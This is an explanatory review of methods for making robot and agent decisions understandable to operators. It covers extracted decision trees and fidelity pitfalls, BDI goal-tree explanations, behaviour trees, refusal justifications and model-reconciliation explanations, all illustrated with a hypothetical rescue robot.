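Training a tree directly on the task avoids the mismatch between teacher and tree. But it is hard to train a tree through the small adjustments used for neural networks, because a tree's output changes in jumps. Moving a threshold from 0.30 to 0.31 may change nothing, or it may change which branch the robot follows. Finding the best tree outright is also hard. *SPOT* (2025), another attempt to train tree policies directly, describes the problem as generally NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently as problems grow.

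*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called SYMPOL that avoids this problem. The tree makes yes-or-no decisions whenever it acts, but the training program treats them as gradual to calculate which way to move each threshold. A neural network estimates future reward during training, but only the tree chooses actions.

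They compared their trees with ordinary neural networks and with trees fitted to those networks afterwards by a simplified version of VIPER. The table gives average rewards over 25 test runs, and higher (or less negative) is better:

| Task | Neural network | Fitted tree, up to 8 levels | Directly trained tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Swing up a two-link arm | −72 | −75 | −80 |
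| Drive a car out of a valley | 95 | 96 | 94 |
| Swing up a pendulum | −191 | −854 | −323 |
| Land a spacecraft | 241 | −150 | −57 |

The directly trained trees averaged about 50 nodes and the fitted trees about 292. On three of the tasks, the choice between them hardly matters. On the pendulum, direct training recovers most of the performance that fitting loses. On the landing task, both types of tree do far worse than the network, so using either would lead to crashes. Marton and colleagues say that trees suit tasks made up of distinct categories better than those governed by physical motion. This suggests using a tree to decide which room G1 enters and a network to steer it round the rubble, although their experiments did not test such a combination.

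The researchers' best argument for readable policies is a fault they found by reading one. An agent had to cross a small grid, avoiding lava, to reach a goal that was always in the top right corner. It succeeded every time, but its tree contained no rule about finding the goal. It had learned to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty space on its left, which in effect made it follow the wall. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, it got stuck. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree did have rules for recognising and entering the goal. Neural networks trained on the original grid failed in the same way, but the problem did not show in their good scores. However, the researchers who read this tree had also built the system, and it would take experiments with users to find out whether an operator would have spotted the fault.

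### How 96 percent agreement can mislead

If the tree drives the robot, its rules match the robot's choices by construction. For any other set of rules, someone has to measure the match. The usual measure of faithfulness, often called fidelity, is agreement over visited states:

agreement = visited states where rules and robot choose the same action / all visited states

A state counts each time the robot visits it, so common situations dominate the score. Suppose G1 has the learned controller from the worked example, which returns when L and (not V or not C) is true. A program extracts a simpler rule, "return when the battery is low and no casualty is in view", and an engineer checks it against 1,000 logged decisions:

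| Situation | Decisions | What G1 did | What the rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery not low | 700 | Did not return | Does not return |
| Battery low, no casualty in view | 250 | Returned | Returns |
| Battery low, casualty in view, corridor clear | 10 | Did not return | Does not return |
| Battery low, casualty in view, corridor not clear | 40 | Returned | Does not return |

The rule matches 96 percent of G1's 1,000 decisions, but only 20 percent of the 50 made when the battery is low and a casualty is in view. An operator who trusted the rule would expect G1 to stay with every casualty it found. But G1 would leave if its battery were low and the corridor were blocked, and the operator might not send anyone else.

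A useful baseline is a rule that always gives the same answer. "Never return" would agree with G1 on 710 of the 1,000 decisions, so a rule can score 71 percent without explaining when G1 returns. If G1 spent even more of its time with a full battery, "never return" could reach 96 percent too.

Reporting agreement separately for each situation the operator cares about, with the number of cases, would be more informative. In the table, the rule agrees with the robot in all 10 decisions with a casualty in view and a clear corridor. Even if those decisions were independent, a rule that disagreed with the robot 26 percent of the time would still match all 10 about once in 20 tries. The decisions may not be independent. If G1 logs one every second, all 10 could come from one encounter with one casualty.

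Bastani and colleagues prove that ranking policies by how often they agree with the teacher can put a worse policy above a better one. In their example, one policy disagrees with the teacher on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer, yet it earns no reward because it gets the decisive step wrong. Another disagrees on a substantial share of steps but earns almost the full reward. This is why VIPER weights each state by how much reward a mistake there would lose.

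For robots that choose an amount, such as a force or a speed, exact agreement is too strict a test, so researchers measure how far the rules' choice is from the original controller's. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, report this fidelity separately from performance and from the size of the rules. Performance needs its own test because small errors can accumulate once the rules control the robot. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that closely matched the original controller's forces on a fixed set of recorded states from the cart and pole. When the tree took control, it switched rapidly between strong pushes in opposite directions, whereas the original controller made smooth adjustments. On a real robot, this switching could wear the motors.

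### Who chooses the predicates

All these methods depend on a vocabulary. In Hayes and Shah's system, the programmer supplies it and so decides in advance which reasons G1 can give.

Suppose, as before, that G1 turns back whenever the camera image darkens, but the vocabulary still contains only low battery, casualty in view and clear corridor. The log might show that in state 001, with a good battery, no casualty and a clear corridor, G1 returned 30 times and drove on 70 times. The contradiction is useful, because it tells the engineer that something outside the vocabulary is affecting the decision. (A controller that sometimes acts at random could produce it as well.)

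But suppose every test mission began in a bright lobby and reached the dark corridors only when the battery was already low. The rule "I return to base when my battery is low" would then agree with 100 percent of the log, even though the low battery did not cause the return. Only a test such as sending G1 into a dark corridor with a full battery would reveal the mistake.

A predicate can also use the wrong threshold. If the programmer defines a low battery as below 20 percent but the learned controller turns back at 27 percent, then at 24 percent G1 will return even though its "low battery" predicate is false. Trees that learn their own thresholds avoid this problem. "Battery below 27 percent" is accurate and still readable, and the operator may learn something from the unexpected number.

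Automatic choice works less well when the robot's inputs mean little to people. Bastani and colleagues gave their Pong tree the positions and speeds of objects instead of the pixels on the screen. They noted that most verification tasks need a model in those terms anyway. This also helps human readers, because a rule about the brightness of a single pixel would explain little to them. Kinská and colleagues' tool suggests predicates from the engineer's description of the model, so its rules are only as meaningful as the variables in that description. The rules that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues extract can test a weighted sum of several inputs. For G1, such a test might be "0.6 × battery level + 0.4 × distance to base is at most 0.3", with both quantities scaled from 0 to 1. One such test can replace many simple ones, which makes the rule set much smaller, but few operators could say what it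 means.

Counting leaves or parameters therefore gives only a rough idea of how readable a set of rules is. Ringer and Tokic did not ask any users, but they acknowledge that people may find a larger tree easier to read if they understand what it tests. Operators could help by listing the distinctions they need before the engineers extract the rules. A rescue operator might ask for the predicate "this room has been searched". If G1's controller has no record of searched rooms, that predicate can describe G1's situation but cannot be a reason for what G1 does.

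## How does a hierarchy of goals explain an action?

An operator can learn from a list of rules when G1 returns to base, but not the purpose of returning. A program can supply that purpose by tracing the action up through a goal hierarchy, provided that engineers built the goals into the controller and the robot chooses its actions by working down from them.

### How a BDI agent chooses what to do

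The best-known controllers of this type are BDI agents, which choose actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The scheme draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the cycle that such an agent repeats. For G1 it would go like this:

1. G1 reads its sensors.
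2. It updates its beliefs, checking the new readings against what it already believes.
3. It works out its desires, meaning the outcomes it might pursue. Here these are to search the room and to keep enough charge.
4. It filters out desires it cannot achieve and commits to some of the rest, which become its intentions.
5. It carries out a plan for those intentions, and the cycle starts again.

Desires can conflict while intentions must be consistent, so G1 can want to search the room and to recharge but cannot commit to both at once. G1's beliefs can be incomplete or wrong. In most BDI systems, a programmer writes the plans in advance and the agent only selects among them. This makes explanation easier, because the plans G1 rejected are stored along with the one it used.

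In AgentSpeak, a well-known BDI programming language, a plan has a trigger, a context condition and a body. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, describe how an agent uses them. The trigger is the event that makes the agent consider the plan, such as a new goal. The context condition has to match the agent's current beliefs. The body lists the actions and subgoals to carry out. If an engineer rewrote most of G1's four-line controller in this form, the plans might be:

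| Trigger | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: search the building | A casualty is in view | Stop, then report the position |
| Goal: search the building | The battery is low and no casualty is in view | Adopt the goal "keep enough charge" |
| Goal: search the building | There is an unsearched room ahead | Adopt the goal "search the room" |
| Goal: keep enough charge | None | Return to base, then recharge |
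| Goal: search the room | None | Enter the room, then scan it |

The first three plans share a trigger, so G1 considers all of them and discards those whose context conditions are false. If more than one is left, it has to choose.

### Reading off the reasons for G1's return

Linking each goal to the plans that serve it gives a tree:

- Search the building (choose one)
  - If a casualty is in view: report the casualty
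    - Stop
    - Report the position
  - If the battery is low and no casualty is in view: keep enough charge
    - Return to base
    - Recharge
  - If there is an unsearched room ahead: search the room
    - Enter the room
    - Scan the room

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives an exact procedure for answering "why did you do that?" from such a tree and a record of what the agent did. Suppose G1 passed the open door with a low battery and no casualty in view, and that driving to base also requires a clear route. The program would collect four sorts of reason:

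1. Goals: it climbs from "return to base" to its parent, "keep enough charge", and adds that goal to the answer. It leaves out "search the building", because that goal only offers a choice and the option G1 took is more informative.
2. Conditions that allowed the action: it collects the context conditions on the path and whatever the action itself required. The battery was low, no casualty was in view, and the route was clear.
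3. Options that G1 could not take: G1 could not report a casualty, because none was in view. That condition is already in the answer.
4. Options that G1 could have taken but did not: there was an unsearched room ahead, so G1 could have searched it. The program records that G1 preferred keeping enough charge to searching the room.

In plain words, the robot answers, "I returned to base because I wanted to keep enough charge. My battery was low, no casualty was in view and the route was clear. I preferred keeping enough charge to searching the room." This answer combines the goal explanation with the predicates of the rule explanation.

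The explanation depends on how the programmer sets up the choice. If G1 tries the plans in a fixed order and uses the first that applies, as in the original rule set, Winikoff's procedure reports no preferences. It cites only the failed conditions of plans higher in the list, so the explanation doesn't mention the unsearched room. This is accurate in the sense that G1 stopped at the second plan and never considered the third. But an operator who wants to know why G1 skipped the room is asking about someone's decision to put recharging above searching.

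### Goals, enabling beliefs and next steps

Maaike Harbers, who worked on explaining the behaviour of agents in virtual training, developed an earlier, simpler method with her colleagues. According to Sado and colleagues, the agent keeps a log of its past mental states and actions, and when someone asks for an explanation, an algorithm selects which beliefs and goals to report. Winikoff notes that the method uses fixed patterns to pick reasons from the tree, whereas his own procedure is general. A typical answer contains the goal and the beliefs that enabled the action. For G1, this would be "I wanted to keep enough charge, and my battery was low."

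Such answers can correct a trainee's false assumptions about what another character knew or wanted. For example, a trainee might blame a simulated colleague for ignoring an order, then learn that the colleague never heard it.

An action can also be explained by a later action that it makes possible. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues generate this kind of reason when an action's result is necessary for another action that can only come after it. G1 can recharge only at base, so it can answer, "I returned to base so that I could recharge." Their program also reports failed attempts. If G1 had tried to enter the room and found the door jammed, it could give that as a reason for going elsewhere.

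None of these reasons, except a failed attempt, tells the operator why G1 recharged when it could have searched the room.

### Preferences between options

Besides beliefs and desires, Winikoff and colleagues use a third kind of reason, taken from Malle's work on how people explain behaviour. People also cite what they like or dislike about an action or its outcome, which Malle calls "valuings". In a BDI agent, valuings become preferences between plans. This builds on *No Pizza for You*, in which Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues had agents select plans according to values.

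One example is a visiting academic who can get bad free coffee from a kitchen, good free coffee from a colleague's office, or very good but expensive coffee from a shop. The programmer labels each option with its quality, cost and distance and ranks these attributes by importance. The program can then explain choosing the shop by reporting that it has the best coffee and that quality matters most. If the choice depended on less important attributes, the program can report that it chose worse coffee because the other coffee was more expensive and farther away.

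For G1 the labels might be:

| Option | Chance of stopping before reaching base | Rooms searched on this trip |
|---|---|---|
| Keep enough charge | 10 percent | 0 |
| Search the room first | 60 percent | 1 |

If getting back to base matters most, G1 can answer that searching the room first would probably have left it stranded. The operator did not learn this when G1 said only that it had to recharge to finish the search. In surveys, people have tended to prefer explanations that include valuings. Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, also found evidence that an explanation with only one reason is too short.

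The labels are part of a faithful explanation only if G1 uses them to choose. If the engineer adds them later to make the answers sound better, they justify the choice without explaining it. There is a similar risk when the program has no labels, because the 2026 procedure infers a preference whenever an option was available and the agent did not take it. An agent that picked at random among the available plans would therefore report that it "preferred" the one it picked.

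### Asking about a specific alternative

Full answers get long in bigger trees. Winikoff shortens them when someone asks a contrastive question, which is why the agent did one thing instead of another. The program drops any goal that both actions serve and any requirement of earlier actions. It keeps the reasons that apply from the point where the two options diverge.

In the coffee example, the agent fetches its own staff card to use the kitchen machine. The answer to "Why did you get your own card?" contains six reasons, including that Ann, the colleague with the good coffee, was not in her office. If the question is narrowed to "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the answer contains two reasons, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

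Winikoff also compared full and contrastive answers on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full answer contained more than about ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly the same, however long the full answer grew. For G1's small tree, the contrastive answer would be no shorter than the full one, because returning to base and entering the room branch apart at the top of the tree.

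Davies and Esfandiari also identify when the alternative became impossible. Their program compares the plan the agent used with the plan that would have produced the alternative, and lists the conditions that only the second plan required. It then searches the log backwards for the last event that made each of these conditions false. In their example, a household robot orders beer online, and its owner asks why it didn't fetch one from the fridge. The program identifies the moment when the robot, standing at the fridge, stopped believing there was beer in it.

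Suppose G1's plan for searching a room also required that the battery was not low. The program could then report that G1 gave up the option at 14:02, when its battery reading fell below 20 percent, and the operator could check what G1 was doing at that time. But with the plans in the table above, G1 could always have searched the room and chose something else. No event ruled out the search, so an explanation would have to cite the preference.

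Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, allow the person and the agent to disagree about what happened. Each has an account of the beliefs, plans and outside events that led to the action, and they reveal these accounts to each other gradually. This could suit a debriefing, but an operator with other robots to watch may not have time for follow-up questions.

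### Behaviour trees

Many robots run on behaviour trees, which came to robotics from video games. The inner nodes set the order in which their children run. For example, a sequence node runs its children one after another and fails if any of them fails, while a fallback node tries its children in turn until one succeeds. The leaf nodes are actions and conditions. Each node reports whether it is running, has succeeded or has failed.

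This structure is convenient for execution but can be too deep and cluttered for explanation. In *Building The Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, Han, Giger and colleagues (2020) simplify it to four levels: the goal, subgoals, steps and actions. They ignore nodes that only manage execution, such as nodes that repeat a failed step, and merge nodes with the same name. They also let condition nodes return a "running" status, because a real robot may need time to check something, such as whether it can reach a screw.

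Their algorithms then answer these questions:

| Question | How the program finds the answer |
|---|---|
| What are you doing? | Name the node that is running |
| Why are you doing this? | Climb to the nearest ancestor with a different name |
| What is your subgoal? | Climb to the top of the current subtree |
| What is your goal? | Name the root of the tree |
| How do you achieve your goal or subgoal? | List the named steps directly below it |
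| What went wrong, and how did you handle it? | Find the failed node and the fallback or retry that followed |

Han and colleagues tried the algorithms on a task from a 2019 robotics competition. A mobile robot with one arm collects screws, gears and other gearbox parts from several stations and delivers them for assembly. One part is a large gear, which the robot must insert into a machine. When asked why it is looking at the machine's chuck, the clamp that holds the gear, the robot answers that it is doing so to detect the chuck. If it cannot raise its torso for a better view, it reports that it could not detect the chuck because lifting the torso failed, and that it is retrying. The second answer is probably more useful, since someone nearby might be able to fix the torso.

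The researchers also applied the algorithms to a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger on a small grid while avoiding tolls, but the answers were less informative. Asked why it is moving right, the taxi answers that it is navigating to the passenger. This doesn't explain that the taxi is making a detour because one toll costs more than three extra moves. Asked why it is dropping off the passenger, it answers, "I drop off passenger in order to go drop off passenger." This happened because two nodes had slightly different names for the same thing, and the algorithm treated one as the purpose of the other.

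Han and colleagues suggest explaining the detour by displaying the taxi's tree beside the tree for the route the person expected, with the differences highlighted. The display shows where the routes diverge, but the person still has to work out that the toll caused the detour.

The two tests also differ in how faithfully the tree reflects the robot's decisions. The gearbox tree runs the robot, so its structure matches what the robot does. In the taxi test, the researchers first computed the best policy and then built a tree from the resulting moves, using a goal and subgoals they supplied themselves. "Navigate to passenger" is a sensible name for a series of moves, but it played no part in choosing them. Neither test involved users, and the researchers say they still need to find out how well non-experts understand the answers.

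These algorithms answer "why?" with only a purpose. If G1 ran on a behaviour tree, it would say that it was returning to base to keep enough charge, but would not mention that the battery was low or that no casualty was in view. An engineer could add those reasons by collecting the condition nodes that G1 checked before reaching the action, much as the BDI procedure collects context conditions.

### Hierarchical task networks

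Some robots use a planner that breaks a large task into smaller ones until it reaches actions the robot can carry out. The programmer supplies methods for breaking down tasks and the conditions for using each method. The result is a hierarchical task network. To inspect a floor, for example, G1's planner might choose a method for visiting the rooms in order, and then a method for entering each room.

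If the planner saves the methods it chose, a program can explain an action by tracing it up through the tasks it belongs to and reporting the conditions of each method, as with a BDI agent. Unlike a BDI agent, the planner makes these choices before G1 moves, so "Because the door was open" might mean only that the planner predicted it would be open. Another difference is that the nodes are tasks, which may not have a stated purpose. "I entered the room as part of inspecting the floor" shows the operator where the action fits in the plan, but not what the inspection is meant to achieve.

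A related structure, the goal-task network, contains both goals and tasks. *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents* (Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, 2018) treats how to generate explanations from such a network as an open question.

### When the robot changes its goal

So far G1 has kept the goal its operator gave it. Some agents can drop a goal, postpone it or adopt a new one, an ability researchers call goal reasoning. An operator who doesn't know the goal has changed will try to explain the robot's actions by the old goal and fail.

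Dannenhauer and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary delivery drone. The drone prefers not to fly over water, and its operator cannot see what it sees. A fire blocks its route to the drop-off point, so it goes round a lake in the other direction. It uses more fuel than expected and flies home across the water. To the operator, it might look as if the drone had secretly picked up a second package. When asked why it crossed the water, the drone answers that it was low on fuel and that getting home outweighed its preference for avoiding water. This is a valuing, and without it the drone's behaviour would look inconsistent.

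In another version, the drone abandons the delivery to airlift the victim of a car crash to hospital. The parent goal, "get the victim to hospital", explains each action but not why the drone gave up the delivery. To explain that decision, the drone needs a record of how it came to adopt the new goal.

In goal-driven autonomy, one design for such agents, the robot predicts what it should observe as it carries out its plan. When an observation doesn't match, it looks for a cause and may set itself a new goal. Sado and colleagues describe ARTUE, an agent that does this in simulation. It infers hidden facts that could explain the mismatch and uses them in planning. If G1 expected a clear corridor but detected rubble, it might infer that the ceiling had collapsed and adopt the goal of warning the operator.

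G1 could explain the new goal by reporting what it expected, what it observed, what it inferred and why it chose the goal. The inference may be wrong, so G1 should report it as a belief, not a fact. Dannenhauer and colleagues argue that agents will need records of such reasoning, but they did not build or test a system that turns the records into answers.

### When the robot refuses an order

When G1 returns, the operator might order it back to search the room. If G1 refuses and explains why, the operator can decide whether to charge the battery, ask someone else for permission or drop the order.

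Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022), in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, demonstrate robots that check an order in four ways before obeying it. They ask whether the speaker has the authority to give it, whether the robot can do it, whether the robot has an obligation or permission to do it, and whether doing it would break a norm. When a check fails, the program that produces the refusal looks up the rule that blocked the action and puts that rule's conditions into words. The demonstrations used a small humanoid robot and a larger one with arms:

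| Order | Reason the robot gave | Rule or record behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over a mug | The mug belongs to Ravenna, who has not given permission | Using someone's property without permission is improper |
| Do a squat | It does not know how to crouch down | It found no entry for crouching among its abilities |
| Walk backward | It has no rear sensors | It may reverse only if it has rear sensors or believes that the area is safe |
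| Release a knife from raised arms | Releasing it is unsafe | The knife could harm the person in front |

A robot that cites a norm when it refuses an instruction is justifying the refusal, because it explains why obeying would be wrong. Here the explanation is also faithful, since the same norm stopped the robot. Scheutz and colleagues contrast this with systems that cannot inspect their own reasoning and make up a plausible account afterwards, which they consider potentially deceptive.

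A faithful explanation can still mislead if it leaves out too much. The robot that refused to walk backward gave only its most important reason, that it had no rear sensors. The person then assured it that the area was safe, which seems reasonable, but the robot refused again because it did not trust that person. If it had first said that it needed either rear sensors or an assurance from someone it trusted, the person would have known that their assurance would not help.

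The squat shows a different problem. The robot had no legs, but it said that it did not know how to crouch. This answer matched its records, which did not list crouching as physically impossible for it. Since the person had already been teaching it movements, the obvious next step would have been a lesson in crouching.

Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, treat norms as flexible constraints that an agent can violate. If G1 broke a norm by leaving a floor half-searched when its battery was almost flat, a good explanation would mention both the norm and the low battery that outweighed it.

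### Where the tree stops

An explanation read from a goal tree is faithful only if the tree was controlling the robot when it acted. If G1's learned reaction to dark corridors were a separate safety routine that could control the wheels, a program that read only the tree might report that G1 turned round to recharge when the safety routine had turned it. To prevent this, the engineer can log which part of the software issued each motor command and have the program consult the tree only for commands that the tree issued.

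Even when the tree selects the robot's actions, it cannot explain the neural networks that may supply the robot's beliefs or carry out those actions. Han and colleagues faced a similar problem in a system without machine learning, because the software that planned the arm's movements was opaque. They suggest breaking such movements into stages so that the robot could at least report that an obstacle had blocked its path.

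The boundary matters more as engineers put more learned components into BDI agents. Agiollo and Omicini, who surveyed this work and sorted it by the part of the agent that the learned model replaces or supports, report dozens of new frameworks a year. If a network only supplies the belief that no casualty is in view, the operator can still see how that belief led G1 to return. But if a network chooses between searching and recharging, the unexplained step is in the middle of the tree, at the choice the operator is asking about, and "I preferred to recharge" would only restate the network's output.

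Agiollo and Omicini also criticise a trend among developers to treat an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions as unnecessary because a learned model seems to work without them. They object mainly that this weakens the engineering of such systems. It would also leave an explanation program with no goals to report except those it inferred from behaviour.

Neither of the two newest methods explains the perception behind an agent's beliefs. Davies and Esfandiari's program can find when a belief changed, but not why a camera system changed it. Winikoff's procedure treats each condition as true or false, so G1 would give the same answer whether its detector reported 51 or 99 percent confidence that nobody was in the room.

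Engineers can narrow the gap by saving the camera image and the detector's confidence with each belief, so that the operator could check the image. For a learned skill, engineers can specify what must be true before it starts and what it should achieve, and G1 can report which condition was not met. The operator would then know that G1 did not get through the door, but not why the network steered it into the door frame.

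## Which reasons should the robot give, and when?

G1's goal tree is small, but its full answer about why it returned to base is already long, with a goal, three conditions and a preference. A tree for a whole rescue mission would produce much longer answers, and the operator has two other machines to watch. G1 therefore has to select its reasons, put them in order and choose how much detail to give. It also has to decide when to explain itself without being asked, since an operator who doesn't know that G1 skipped a room won't ask about it.

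### Explaining what surprises people

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, surveyed 33 people from several academic institutions about a robot that helps in a kitchen. Participants read at least three of six short scenarios in which the robot did something unexpected. They rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated how useful six possible explanations were.

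Across 120 responses, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so the chance of a yes rose by less than a factor of 3.3. Assuming the fitted equation uses ratings of 1 to 5, it gives a 42 percent chance of wanting an explanation at a rating of 1 (no surprise), 71 percent at 2 and 89 percent at 3. Surprise is therefore a sensible trigger for explanations, although quite a few unsurprised people wanted one too. The confidence interval may be too narrow because each person gave several responses, which the analysis appears to treat as independent.

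Wang and colleagues turned this finding into an algorithm for BDI agents. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions the person expects to come next. If the robot's next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it, so it does not explain the same pair of actions twice. A robot that starts with empty lists explains every pair once. A designer can avoid this by entering obvious pairs in advance, such as opening a door and driving through it. The robot can also keep separate lists for different people, because someone who ordered it to clean the kitchen expects it to go there, but a bystander may not.

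However, the lists do not account for the situation. Suppose G1 explains its first return to base from the corridor and adds "return to base" to the list for "drive along the corridor". The next time it passes an unsearched room and goes home, it will say nothing, even if its reason is different. The published procedure also compares only actions within one plan, so it never checks a plan's first action. In the paper's main example, someone asks the robot to put used cups from the table into the dishwasher, and the robot surprisingly goes to the dishwasher first, although the table is closer. Since this is the plan's first action, a programmer would have to compare it with the robot's last action before the plan.

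A second algorithm selects what to say by collecting the context conditions that the current plan inherits from the plans above it in the goal tree. It then finds the first upcoming action that will change one of these conditions, and reports the conditions together with the actions up to that point. In the kitchen example, the robot would explain that the cup is used, the dishwasher is closed and its hand is empty, so it is going to the dishwasher to open it. G1 would report, "My battery is low and no casualty is in view, so I am returning to base to recharge."

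That explanation is short and mostly relevant, but it leaves out the unsearched room. In a deeper tree, the explanation would include more inherited conditions, and the algorithm has no way to rank them, so it gives the robot's empty hand as much weight as the closed dishwasher. Wang and colleagues built a working prototype, but the survey came before the algorithms, so its participants did not rate the algorithms' output.

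### Goals or beliefs?

The survey's six types of explanation received very different ratings. The examples in this table apply them to G1:

| The explanation contains | Example for G1 | Mean usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | "My battery is low and no casualty is in view." | 4.38 |
| Key contextual factors and a redundant action | The same, plus "Later I will drive back to the corridor." | 4.06 |
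| Many current beliefs | Everything G1 believes about its battery, the corridor and the rooms | 3.88 |
| Many current intentions | Everything G1 plans to do on this trip | 3.34 |
| A high-level goal | "I am searching the building." | 1.59 |
| The unexpected action | "I am returning to base." | 1.53 |

Stating a high-level goal was hardly better than repeating the action, which seems to conflict with earlier studies in which goals did well. In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017) programmed a small humanoid Nao robot as a BDI agent to support people managing type 1 diabetes. The robot explained its actions by either its goals or its beliefs. Among 19 children and 19 adults, the adults were significantly more inclined than the children to prefer goals. This comparison between age groups does not show how strongly either group preferred goal-based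 explanations.

*The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* reports a larger survey, in which Kopecka, Such and Luck asked 468 people to rate explanations of 28 actions by a domestic robot. Each explanation gave a belief, a goal, both, or only a restatement of the action. Explanations that gave both were the most useful overall. The extra length may have helped, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that length alone is not enough, since long lists of beliefs and intentions scored below a few well-chosen facts.

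The level of the goal could explain most of the apparent conflict. Kopecka and colleagues draw on Malle's observation that people can often infer a goal from an action, because people in familiar situations tend to want similar things. Beliefs are harder to infer. In the dishwasher example, the user has just given the robot its high-level goal, so repeating it adds nothing. "To open the dishwasher" is also a goal, but it is lower in the tree and explains the detour. Similarly, the operator already knows that G1 is searching the building but may not know that it needs to recharge.

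According to Wang and colleagues, Harbers and her colleagues found that how abstract a goal is affects how well users understand an agent. This fits the explanation, but the surveys differed in other ways that could have affected the ratings. Wang and colleagues' participants rated all six explanations of the same action, which may have made the bare goal look especially poor next to the fuller ones. Kopecka and colleagues showed one explanation per action, each on its own page. A direct test would keep the action and scene the same and change only the level of the goal.

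People's preferences also differ, and they are not the only thing that matters. In the propositions accompanying his thesis, *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, Kaptein states that children can follow a robot's suggestions more often when it gives no explanation. A designer who wanted only obedience might then leave the reasons out, but a rescue operator sometimes has to overrule G1 and needs the reasons even if they make agreement less likely.

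### The smallest correction to the listener's model

If a reason is useful when it supplies something the listener lacks, a robot could choose reasons by comparing its own model of the task with the listener's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which the robot looks for corrections to the listener's model that would make the robot's plan seem best to the listener.

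Let M_R be the robot's model, which includes the state of the world, the robot's goals, and the effects and costs of its actions. Let M_H be what the listener believes that model to be, and D the set of single facts on which the two differ. For a plan π and a model M, cost(π, M) is what the plan would cost if M were true, and best(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan that would reach the goal. If π is the robot's cheapest plan in M_R, a set of corrections E taken from D is a complete explanation when:

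cost(π, M_H + E) = best(M_H + E)

Here M_H + E is the listener's model after the corrections. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest E that satisfies the equation.

Suppose G2 has to reach a casualty and chooses the side corridor, which takes 6 minutes. The operator's floor plan, which predates the collapse, also shows a main corridor that takes 4 minutes and a route through a storeroom that takes 9. G2 knows three facts that the operator does not:

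- Rubble blocks the main corridor.
- The storeroom's far door has jammed.
- A hole in the storeroom wall has opened a shortcut, which would cut that route to 5 minutes if the door worked.

The table shows how G2's report would change the operator's estimates, in minutes:

| G2 reports | Main corridor | Side corridor | Storeroom | Best route for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | 9 | Main corridor |
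| Rubble | Blocked | 6 | 9 | Side corridor |
| Door | 4 | 6 | Blocked | Main corridor |
| Hole | 4 | 6 | 5 | Main corridor |
| Rubble and hole | Blocked | 6 | 5 | Storeroom |
| Rubble and door | Blocked | 6 | Blocked | Side corridor |
| All three | Blocked | 6 | Blocked | Side corridor |

Mentioning the rubble alone is enough to make G2's choice look right, but neither of the other facts would be enough on its own. G2 could also report only the differences that affect actions in its own plan, which would show the operator that the plan can work. Here that explanation would contain nothing, because the side corridor is clear in both models.

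If G2 reports only the rubble, the operator may later find the explanation incomplete. For example, if G2 mentions the hole in the wall while explaining another trip, the operator will see a 5-minute route through the storeroom and wonder why G2 didn't take it. Reporting both the rubble and the jammed door prevents this, whatever else the operator learns from G2. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally monotonic explanation. It adds only one fact here and is probably worth giving on a long mission.

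*Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019) describes a search for a short explanation that starts from the listener's model and adds corrections step by step. The program must recompute the best plan for each combination of corrections it tries. Ten differences between the listener's model and the robot's allow 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, but the search can stop at the first one that works if it tries smaller combinations first.

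A complete explanation shows that a plan is good according to the robot's model, whichever algorithm found the plan. If a planner chose the plan by minimising cost in that model, the facts in the explanation also helped determine its choice. With a learned controller, such as the one that turns G1 round in dark corridors, a program might find a correction that makes returning to base look best even though the corrected fact played no part in the decision.

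### Testing model reconciliation with people

Chakraborti and colleagues tried the method in two studies with maps of a damaged building. In the first, participants played the robot. They saw the true map with a planned route, and a teammate's outdated map, which they annotated to show the teammate that the route was correct and optimal. The 12 participants who received only this instruction mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another 10, who were also asked to use as little information as possible, mostly produced minimally complete explanations. People can evidently give such explanations, but they may not unless they have a reason to be brief.

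Participants agreed more strongly that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some also compared the costs of the route and particular alternatives. Explanations of completed actions can sometimes be shorter. A listener who thought a corridor was blocked can work out that it was clear once the robot has driven through it.

In the second study, 27 participants played the commander outside the building. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's route and judged whether it was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. High scores earned a cash bonus. The explanations appeared as changes to the participant's map. Participants who asked for one judged most routes correctly. They also generally noticed when an explanation showed only that the route would work.

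This is good evidence that people can use such explanations. It doesn't show how much the explanations improved their judgement, because every participant could ask for one, leaving no comparison group. The models also differed only in where the rubble was, and the program had complete information about what was on each participant's map.

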